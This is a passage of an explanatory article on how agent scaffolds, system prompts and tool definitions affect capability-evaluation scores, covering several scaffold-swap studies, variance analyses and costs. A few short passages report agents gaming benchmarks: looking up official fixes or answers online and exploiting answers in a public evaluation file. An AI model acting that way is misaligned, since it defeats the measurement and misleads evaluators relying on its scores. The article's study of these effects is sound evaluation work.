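# Versioning agent scaffolds, system prompts and tool definitions in capability evaluations

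## What a scaffold is, and what a capability score measures

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or keep notes from one request to the next. To have it do a task such as fixing a bug, developers surround it with ordinary software that gives it instructions, carries out the commands it proposes and returns the results. This software is the scaffold, and a model running inside one is an AI agent. The scaffold includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task) and the tool definitions (the name, description and parameters that the model sees for each tool). It also includes the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the code that manages the growing history, and the rules for retrying and stopping.

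A capability evaluation measures what such an agent can do. The evaluator picks a set of tasks, runs the agent on each and reports the share it solved. Companies and outside testers use these scores to compare models, track progress and judge whether a model has become dangerously skilled at something. Versioning a scaffold means recording exactly which scaffold produced each score, so that readers can tell whether two scores came from the same setup.

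Many writers call the scaffold a "harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word from draft-horse tack to software test rigs, then to the suites that grade language models, and finally to the layer around an agent's model. It defines a harness by four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what the model sees; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Read strictly, the third condition would exclude some very simple agents whose history just grows. For measurement, a broader definition that includes them is more useful, because even a crude wrapper affects the score.

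### One coding task, step by step

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives agents real bug reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*). Two public scaffolds, Codex CLI and mini-swe-agent, show how an agent would work through such a task. Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its inner loop in detail. The other scaffold, mini-swe-agent, comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, and its core takes about 100 lines of Python, according to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page.

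The scaffold first assembles a prompt. Codex sends its instructions, a list of tool definitions, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any extra instructions from the user's own files, the current directory and, last, the user's request. Its shell tool definition consists of a name, a short description and parameters for the command, the working directory and a time limit. Codex also offers a planning tool, web search and any tools the user has connected, whereas mini-swe-agent offers only the command line. The scaffold determines the choice of tools and nearly all of the wording. However, Bolin notes that OpenAI's server, not the Codex program, sets the order of the first three items and writes the system message among them. A complete copy of the program's files would therefore not fully record what the model read.

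The model then replies with either a closing message or a tool call, such as a request to print a source file. Nothing has happened in the repository yet. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that the surrounding software has to validate and dispatch a proposed action before it is executed, and sometimes has to reject or repair it.

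The scaffold parses the model's reply. Some model providers return tool calls as structured data; otherwise a parser has to find the command in running text. When mini-swe-agent cannot parse a reply, it adds an error message to the conversation and continues, according to the blog post *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025). Another scaffold might silently correct the reply or count it as a failure. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that one configuration may accept an attempted action that another rejects or retries, even though the model's output is the same.

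A scaffold's designers also choose how to execute the model's actions. mini-swe-agent starts a fresh process for every command, so changing directory in one command has no effect on the next, while other scaffolds keep a single shell session open. OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, includes a check for whether an action needs confirmation before it runs. If the project's tests run longer than the scaffold's time limit, the model gets a timeout error where it might have had a test result.

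The scaffold then returns the output to the model whole, cut to a maximum length, or rearranged into labeled fields. The output joins the history, which the model reads again at the next call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so it can't see anything the scaffold leaves out. On long tasks, the history can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold, while mini-swe-agent appends every step and never condenses it.

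Finally, the scaffold decides whether to continue. Codex ends its turn when the model sends a message without a tool call. mini-swe-agent ends when a command's output begins with an agreed marker, or when the run reaches its limit on steps or cost. In EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified mini agentic*, a version of the test that copies mini-swe-agent's settings, the model must print the marker followed by its patch. If a model fixes the bug and then only announces that it is done, Codex treats the turn as complete, but under the marker rule the model has submitted nothing.

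Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, reduce all this to three procedures. Let s_t be the state of the run at step t: history, files, remaining budget and so on. Then

- C builds the context the model reads: c_t = C(s_t);
- the model M produces an action a_t, drawn from its distribution of replies to c_t;
- U carries out the action, collects the observation o_t and produces the next state s_{t+1};
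- T inspects the state and either ends the run or sends it round again.

The scaffold consists of C, U and T. The model appears in the second line, and sometimes inside U as well, since many scaffolds use the same model to summarize old history.

### What surrounds the scaffold

A score also depends on things other than the scaffold, and the sources differ slightly in how they separate the two. The rest of the argument relies on the division in the table.

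| Part | What it does | In the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Prepares what the model reads, carries out its actions, ends the run | Codex CLI or mini-swe-agent |
| Evaluation runner | Hands out tasks, starts the agent, grades the result | The program that launches the agent on each bug report and runs the tests afterwards |
| Task environment | Holds the files and services on which actions take effect | A sealed container with the repository inside |
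| Dataset | Supplies the tasks and their criteria of success | The bug reports and the tests that a fix must pass |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the model generates each reply | Randomness, maximum reply length, reasoning effort |

Reasoning effort sets how much a model deliberates before it answers. Raising it does not reliably improve accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs where they compared effort levels.

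The same project shows that a runner and a scaffold can be cleanly separated. Its runner accepts any scaffold that exposes one function, which takes a task and returns the responses, and it can execute the scaffold in a separate environment from the benchmark's code. *Work Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, placing OpenHands, SWE-agent, Codex and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) on the agent's side and Harbor, Inspect AI and the SWE-bench grading software on the evaluator's.

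In practice, the runner and the scaffold can overlap. EvalScope's version of SWE-bench is a runner with a built-in agent loop, so installing the runner also installs a scaffold. Anthropic defines its "evaluation harness" as the infrastructure that, among other things, provides instructions and tools, which the model reads. It helps to classify each piece of text by its function rather than by the program it came from. Zhu and colleagues offer a workable rule for instructions: a required answer format or an assigned role belongs to the benchmark, while worked examples, planning routines and advice on recovering from errors belong to the scaffold.

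Some items, such as budgets, are hard to classify even with that rule. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, list the maximum number of steps and the timeouts among the properties of the harness. Wang and colleagues treat the overall deadline as a condition that all harnesses share, outside the harness itself, but count each product's output limits and sampling settings as part of the harness because they run each product largely as released. *AgentCompass* (2026), which describes a general-purpose runner, groups the sampling settings with the model. All three choices are reasonable, so a reader told only that "the harness was the same" could interpret it in three different ways.

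The term *configuration* avoids the dispute over what counts as part of a scaffold. A configuration is one model in one scaffold with one fixed set of settings, run on one task set. It includes token budgets, step limits, timeouts and sampling settings, whoever sets them, because each can change whether the model solves a task. For example, a run that stops early can fail a task that a longer run would have solved.

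The adapter, the code that presents a benchmark's tasks to a scaffold in the form the scaffold expects, is also part of what a capability score measures. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a comparison of four general-purpose scaffolds, a common adapter initializes the tasks and connects the models through each scaffold's own interface, while the original benchmark software does the grading. Connecting a scaffold can involve changing it. Kapoor and colleagues report that they modified scaffolds to prevent failures and added a software layer so that agents written for one company's models could run on another's, so strictly speaking they tested their own version of each scaffold.

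### The score as a function of two things

Zhang and colleagues write the benchmark score of a model M under a harness H as B(M, H). With S for scaffold, this becomes B(M, S), where the task set and all other settings stay fixed. Models do not give the same answer every time, so B is best understood as an average over possible runs. If the agent solves task i with probability p_i(M, S), and there are n tasks, then

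B(M, S) = (1/n) × [p_1(M, S) + … + p_n(M, S)],

and one pass through the tasks gives an estimate of this number. The scoring rule has to stay fixed as well. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts: the chance that three attempts all succeed is about 42 percent. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is about 98 percent. All three figures describe the same agent.

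The notation has no term B(M), because an evaluator can observe a model's score only in some scaffold. Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap supports a claim about the models, conditional on that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the gap is between two complete systems, and the scores don't show how much of it is due to the models.

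A model's score in one scaffold is a lower bound on the best score it could reach in any scaffold. If M scores 46 percent in scaffold S₁, then max over S of B(M, S) is at least about 46 percent, but the result in S₁ doesn't show how much higher it could be. Scores can differ substantially between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite 45.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold and 55.4 percent in another.

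Failing a task is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to do it. The model may have been unable to find the bug, but it's also possible that the history had lost the relevant file, the parser rejected a valid command, or the tests ran past the time limit. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. The task itself may also be broken, which Anthropic advises is the more likely explanation when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts.

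Successes also need careful interpretation, because a scaffold can do much of the work itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes levels of help from the scaffold. At one extreme, the scaffold performs every critical step and the model only fills in slots in a template, so all the models score equally high. Differences between models appear at the other extreme, where the model has to do everything. A high score obtained with the most help measures what the pair can do but is weak evidence of what M can do. A score also doesn't set a lower bound on a model's skill if the agent cheated. The logs of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* include agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of working on the task.

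Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by changing its scaffold, prompts or tools, giving it a larger budget, or training it further. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measured and the score the model would reach with better elicitation.

That gap is the main worry for anyone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, since someone else may later build the better scaffold. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore advised testers to use the best scaffolding and tools available, including at least step-by-step reasoning and command-line access. METR described its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the assumptions behind such tests, says that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question". Answering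 it requires at least a record of what the testers tried, and S is a large part of that record.

Yet S is often the worst-documented term. Reports identify the model and the dataset precisely but often give only the scaffold's name, which can cover many versions and settings. "Codex CLI" covers many releases, its default instructions differ between models, and a user's settings file can replace them altogether. "mini-swe-agent" covers a first and a second version, with a migration guide between them, and EvalScope's imitation of it lets the evaluator choose how the model issues commands. The missing detail is often available. For example, PyPI lists mini-swe-agent 2.2.8 with a hash of the file, which distinguishes it from any other package. If a results table gives only "mini-swe-agent" and a percentage, readers can't tell which package ran or with what settings.

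## How far a change of scaffold moves the score

Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 10 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold than in another, and researchers disagree on whether a gap of that size is typical. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often matters at least as much as the choice of model, a claim they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that replacing one widely used scaffold with another changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold did. Both teams tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, five months apart.

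In the basic experiment, a scaffold swap, the same model attempts the same tasks with two different scaffolds. The difference in score ranges from undetectable to almost 50 points.

### Experiments with large effects

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) and GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were within a point of one another. They wrote the scaffolds for the experiment. The minimal scaffold appends every step to the history, describes all its tools at length and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one condenses old steps, offers fewer tools and retries after errors. The full one adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Each pair of model and scaffold ran twice, with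 at most 50 steps per task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

Models scored 8.5 to 13 points higher in the full scaffold than in the minimal one, while the best and worst models in any one scaffold were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-5.4 leading in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. These changes are weaker evidence than the overall gain, because some depend on a difference of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

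In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered four predictions, then ran five models in three scaffolds. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The first scaffold, ReAct, was a plain loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. Each agent tried every question three times.

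The largest gap was 28 points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater and 56 percent in ReAct. Only part of this gap is due to the scaffolds' design. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned a value that the client software could not read, which ended 314 attempts, all in the two structured scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if those attempts are excluded and 14 if they count as failures. Neither treatment is clearly right, because excluding them may remove difficult questions from one side only, and counting them as failures penalizes a scaffold for a connection fault.

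The scaffolds' tools also differed, with ReAct having a web browser and the other two a search tool and a text editor. The cleanest comparison is therefore between the two structured scaffolds, which had identical tools. Opus's scores on the harder questions differed by only 1 to 4 points between these two, depending on how the broken attempts are treated. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the difference was 20 to 26 points.

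The predictions fared unevenly:

- At least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on the easier questions. This held: Haiku's gap was 23 to 25 points.
- Stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions this failed, since Opus had the largest gap of all.
- The planner, actor and rater would beat ReAct on the harder questions but not on the easier ones. The advantage on the harder questions was clear only for Anthropic's models.
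- Planning first would help with questions that involve reading files. This failed, although only 16 questions came with documents.

The second failure is less decisive than it looks, because Opus's large gap comes from the comparison with ReAct, which uses different tools. Between the scaffolds with the same tools, Haiku was far more sensitive to the change of scaffold than either stronger model, as Starace had predicted.

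The widest gaps come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Zhang and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a small version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a scaffold made for navigating and editing code repositories, but 34 percent in the leaderboard's own generalist scaffold. With the same change, GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent and OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. These results show how much a poorly suited scaffold can lower a score, but they are weak evidence of how much scores differ between two good coding scaffolds.

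Public leaderboards offer many more comparisons, though nobody designed them as experiments. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out which models and scaffolds were used in submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in nine, had a gap of 29.8 points. The gap grows with the number of scaffolds, and the teams differed in effort as well as in software. Scaffold names are also unreliable labels, since three submissions with the same scaffold name and the same model solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

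### The rerun as a yardstick

Rerunning the same configuration usually gives a slightly different score, because a model draws its replies partly at random and one early choice can change what an agent does later. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten reruns of a single setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The score gap after a scaffold swap includes this variation too, and only reruns of the same configuration show how much of the gap to expect from chance.

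Chance is most easily mistaken for a scaffold effect when there are few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a change of scaffold on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 26.7 points lower in a ReAct scaffold than in one built on tool calls, a difference of four tasks. Without a rerun, it is unclear how many of those four would have changed anyway. However, ReAct came last for all three models tested, which makes pure chance less likely.

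Liu and Han designed their study around reruns. They ran seven models in three unmodified scaffolds: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent). All seven attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had estimated would take a person more than an hour. Four also attempted most of the remaining tasks, 445 of which could be scored. Liu and Han reran every model at least once, and reran five in all three scaffolds.

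The main measure is the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the 45 hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13 percent for both a rerun and a scaffold swap. Changing the model and keeping the scaffold flipped 26 percent. After a scaffold swap, a model also edited nearly the same set of files as after a rerun, while a different model edited a detectably different set.

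A little algebra shows what equal flip rates can establish. Suppose that scaffold A solves task i with probability p_i and scaffold B solves it with probability q_i, and that attempts are independent. Then

- a rerun of A flips the task with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i);
- a rerun of B flips it with probability 2q_i(1 − q_i);
- a swap flips it with probability p_i(1 − q_i) + q_i(1 − p_i).

The swap probability minus the average of the two rerun probabilities is (p_i − q_i)². So the extra flips caused by a swap equal the average squared difference between the two scaffolds' chances of success.

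If a new scaffold turned a tenth of the tasks from certain failures into certain successes, the flip rate would be 10 percentage points higher for a scaffold swap than for a rerun. If it raised the chance of success on every task by 5 points, the flip rate would be only a quarter of a point higher. So equal flip rates are good evidence that no scaffold solves a large group of tasks that another cannot, but they are poor evidence against a small improvement spread evenly across tasks.

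On the larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han compared the pass rates of three pairs of scaffolds on each of four models. In eight of these twelve comparisons, the 90 percent interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The choice of scaffold could still change a single model's pass rate by 2 or 3 points, because even this set is too small to detect such differences reliably.

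One of their cases shows how a single run can mislead a team into reporting a scaffold effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

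Two smaller studies also found modest differences. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with three other scaffolds on 58 chains of successive coding requests, using four models. Depending on the comparison, 67 to 90 percent of the chains got the same verdict in mini-SWE-agent and the other scaffold, and none of the other scaffolds raised any model's pass rate. Each comparison used one attempt per scaffold, so some of the differing verdicts are probably due to chance.

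By the same standard, the gains of 8.5 to 13 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment look real, because the two runs in each pair never differed by more than one point. But such close agreement is surprising. If 13 of 100 tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to the next, the totals would typically differ by about three. Even if only six switched, the two runs would rarely be within one point of each other in all nine pairs. Counting the tasks that switched would show whether these agents were unusually repeatable.

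### Shares of the variance

Another way to compare the two influences is to divide up the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. Take every model in every scaffold. Part of the spread arises because some models do better on average across the scaffolds, and part because some scaffolds do better on average across the models. The rest is interaction: a particular pair scores higher or lower than its two averages would predict. In the notation of B(M, S),

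Var(B) = Var over models of the model averages + Var over scaffolds of the scaffold averages + interaction.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied a more elaborate version of this to two public leaderboards, using a statistical model from educational testing. It treats each agent as a test taker and each task as a test question:

log-odds that the agent solves task i = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − difficulty of task i.

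On all 166 usable SWE-bench Verified submissions, this analysis attributes 53 percent of the variance in ability to the model, 38 percent to the scaffold and 9 percent to the pair. The scaffold's share is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. When a strong model has run only in its maker's own scaffold, the data can't separate their effects. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 submissions in which every model ran in more than one scaffold and every scaffold ran more than one model. The scaffold's share fell to 14 percent, with an uncertainty range from 2 to 39. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks with far more overlap between models and scaffolds, the scaffold's share was 8 percent, with a range from 4 to 14. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) has a similar problem across several benchmarks. Most scaffolds occur in only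 one of them, so its estimate of the scaffold's overall effect is imprecise.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete comparison of current models across scaffolds. The team wrote 100 everyday tasks for personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and ran 18 models in all five of their scaffolds, with 900 attempts for each pairing of model and scaffold. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.3 points, compared with 47.9 points between the best and worst model in the same scaffold.

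The table shows these results alongside Zhang and colleagues' grid. Bulut's shares refer to ability on the log-odds scale, and the other shares are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: 3 similar models, 3 scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Bulut: SWE-bench Verified, overlapping submissions | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut: Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
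| Koc and colleagues: 18 models, 5 scaffolds | 94% | under 1% | 5–6% |
| Koc and colleagues: the 5 best models only | 19% | 40% | 41% |

The last two rows use the same benchmark, scaffolds and attempts. Restricting the comparison to the five best models raises the scaffold's share of the variance from under 1 percent to 40 percent, mainly because the gap between models falls from 47.9 points to 7.9. The median gap between scaffolds rises only from 8.3 to 9.6 points. A variance share therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared, and a different set can reverse it.

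The 88 percent attributed to the scaffold in Zhang and colleagues' grid depends heavily on their choice of three nearly equal models. They say their thesis covers only comparable models, and the results for the five best models in the newer grid are consistent with it. Koc and colleagues caution that they picked those five by their scores, so the result may not hold for strong models in general. But readers most want to know which model is better when the models are close, and an unrecorded change of scaffold can then easily outweigh the difference between them.

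The column for pairs also needs careful interpretation. Bulut points out that it includes true interaction between model and scaffold, but also chance variation between runs and any unrecorded difference in scaffold version or number of attempts. Repeated submissions under the same labels differed by more than measurement error can explain, so poor records account for some of the apparent interaction.

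### Why the studies disagree

The scaffold's effect on the score can look large compared with the model's because the models are similar, but that doesn't explain why one team's scaffolds differed by 8.5 to 13 points while most of another team's stayed within 5 points on the same benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues designed the minimal scaffold as a bare baseline. Developers rarely ship products without retries or history management, so the gap between that baseline and a full scaffold overstates the difference between two products. But a simple scaffold is not necessarily weak. mini-SWE-agent is also very bare, and on average it scored within 2 points of Claude Code.

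The step limits also differed. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task, and in their logs, agents in the minimal scaffold reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. Liu and Han allowed 300. On their hard tasks, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average, nearly three times the other team's limit. Wasting steps makes a scaffold fail more tasks under a tight limit but has little effect when steps are plentiful.

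*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) also fits this explanation. Lewis limited an agent to a context window of about 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Better handling of old tool output and stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

The best-measured loss in Liu and Han's study also involves a limit, in this case on reply length. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger task set. In 34 attempts, the model's reply hit the maximum length and OpenCode let the run end; 33 of these attempts failed. Claude Code hit its own maximum in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue. Quadrupling OpenCode's maximum raised its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, a gain just short of statistical significance.

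A scaffold's fit with the task and the quality of its connection to the benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han mention a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a complete one, a gap that reflects the evaluator's integration work. Access to information can have a similar effect. Before Liu and Han cut off the internet, the agent had looked up the official bug fix online in 71 percent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they audited. If only one scaffold had offered web access, it might have seemed to make the model a better programmer.

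The kind of task explains less of how far a change of scaffold moves the score. Liu and Han repeated their comparison on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, though with only one model. On spreadsheet editing, all the scaffolds scored within 2 points of each other. On data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

How strictly a task is graded may matter more than its subject. In Koc and colleagues' restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right venue, but only 220 passed, mostly because the rest did not name every file they were supposed to cite. Under such a rule, a scaffold instruction about citing sources could plausibly shift the score without making the agent any better at choosing restaurants.

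A model's strength also doesn't reliably predict how much the scaffold affects its score. In the same grid, the score of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three best models, varied by 11.5 points across scaffolds, while that of the weakest, GPT-6 Luna, varied by 6.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full had almost the same average score, but the first varied by only 4.2 points and the second by 17.9. These results give little support to the hope that scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve.

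These differences between similar models suggest that a scaffold's effect depends on the model, often enough to change which scaffold is better. OpenCode, which did so badly with Qwen3.8-27B, led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, but by under 2 points with the same model on the larger set. Liu and colleagues tested nine combinations from the SWE-bench leaderboard, each with two scaffolds and two models, and in six of them the gap between the scaffolds depended significantly on the model.

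Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. Koc and colleagues found that in Claude Code, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 55.4 percent. In OpenAI's Codex, Fable passed 60.0 percent and Astra 64.7 percent, so each model did better than its rival in its own maker's scaffold. Applying the same correction to every model tested in a given scaffold would not fix this, because the right correction would differ from model to model.

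The results suggest that switching between two established scaffolds usually moves a score by a few points, provided both are properly integrated and have generous limits. Gaps of around 10 points are common enough in particular pairs that only testing can rule them out. Gaps of 30 points or more come from ill-suited scaffolds, small samples, or leaderboard entries that differ in much more than the scaffold.

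### Cost and fixed budgets

Two scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. Liu and Han calculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and the model vendor's list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference well within chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the cheapest and most expensive scaffolds differed in cost by only 8 percent.

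A scaffold with shorter instructions and tool definitions doesn't always use fewer tokens overall. Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's about 800, and the model receives them again at every step. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, because it needed more steps and its history kept growing.

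Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent. Goose's counter may omit some tokens, which would inflate this ratio. Its total of 28,000 tokens per solved task with one model is roughly 750 per turn, and an agent that resends its instructions and history each turn would normally need far more. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. The estimate of 3 to 4 times, which applies one price list to all the scaffolds, is safer.

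Low token use can also be a sign of failure. *When Agents Fail* reports that in two of the scaffolds, the model Kimi K2.7 used few tokens on the ClawMark benchmark and scored only about 12. An agent that gives up early costs little to run, so cost per solved task is more informative than cost per attempt.

These costs affect scores once an evaluation fixes the budget. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one attempt in Claude Code costs as much as three or four in OpenCode, and extra attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. A limit on each attempt can have an even stronger effect. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, where each of the three scaffolds had passed about 83 percent of tasks, and counted as failed every attempt that had produced more than about 7,900 output tokens. Claude Code's score dropped to 53.5 percent, OpenCode's to 49.2 percent and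 mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7 percent. Because they applied the limit only after the runs, agents told about it in advance might have used fewer tokens, and the gap between scaffolds might have been smaller.

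## Which parts of a scaffold move the score

A scaffold swap replaces the instructions, tools, history management and stopping rules at once, so it can't show which of them changed the score. Liu and Han found that a swap changes about as many task outcomes as a rerun, but one component could still help while another hurts. A version record has to cover every component that can change the score on its own. To find those components, researchers have to change one at a time and keep the rest fixed.

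There is no agreed list of scaffold components. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that rewrites scaffolds automatically, divides a scaffold into role, working procedure, tools and memory. It ignores the format of actions, observations and error messages as "non-essential to practical performance", but the format in which an agent submits its work has one of the largest effects on the score of any component.

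### Instructions

The model rereads the system prompt at every call, so any change to it can affect every step. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) raised the concern that formatting changes matter even when they leave a prompt's content unchanged. If current models are still sensitive to such changes, even a stray line break counts as a change to the scaffold.

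Newer experiments with agents have changed the content of the instructions. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA, a method that rewrites an agent's standing instructions after feedback on practice tasks. The agent was GPT-5 in Codex, which could look up written procedures in a library. On office workflows from EnterpriseOps-Gym, the rewritten instructions raised the pass rate on new tasks from 18.9 to 24.1 percent. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers a wider range of software, the pass rate went from 8.3 to 7.4 percent, within the margin of error. GPT-5 used almost none of the procedures with its default instructions, but in one variant of the experiment it used 31 percent of them with the new ones.

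Adding a single step can also raise the score. Hao and colleagues noticed that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting, which left an empty patch for the grader. Telling the agent to inspect its patch before finishing raised the pass rate by over 2 percent. This gain probably depends on how the evaluation runner collects the work. If it compares the final files with the original commit, committing early does no harm and the extra check has little to fix.

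Effects of this size are also hard to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified, which estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the benchmark and a 1-point gain about 36. Few teams will run that many to test one sentence of a prompt, so recording every wording change is safer than judging in advance which ones matter.

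An instruction can lower a score without making the agent any less skilled. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment on machine-learning tasks in which agents raised their visible scores by exploiting the answers in a public evaluation file. Explicitly banning this mostly stopped it. But agents don't follow every instruction, as a comparison of tool interfaces shows.

### Tools

Tool definitions determine which actions the model can take and take up space in every request. The 2024 SWE-agent paper showed that a coding agent is more capable with an interface designed for a model than with a plain shell. Results that Guo and colleagues collected for a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are consistent with this. The model solved 316 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, which has shell and editing tools, and 264 in the more minimal mini-SWE-agent. However, the sources of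 these figures did not always use the same model snapshots, reasoning settings or retry limits, so the tools may account for only part of the 10-point gap.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving an agent the same operations. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which an outside service publishes a list of tools that any compatible agent can use. The other is a shell, where the model relies on its knowledge of ordinary command-line programs. The experiment covered seven scaffolds and used one task, in which the agent had to find an issue in a GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. The five scaffolds that support MCP ran the task both with GitHub's 44 MCP tools and with the command line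 alone. A program checked the repository afterwards, so an agent could not pass just by reporting success.

The interface made no difference to the overall completion rate. Agents completed 16 of 19 runs with the command line and the same number with MCP. In later repeats on two open-weight models, they completed 25 of 29 with each. The interface may still matter for particular pairings of model and scaffold. Without the smaller model, agents completed all 14 repeats with the command line and 12 of 15 with MCP. All three failures came from GLM-5.2 in the qwen-code scaffold, a pairing that had also failed with MCP in the first set. Alier Forment and colleagues excluded the smaller model after seeing the results, so this pattern needs a separate test.

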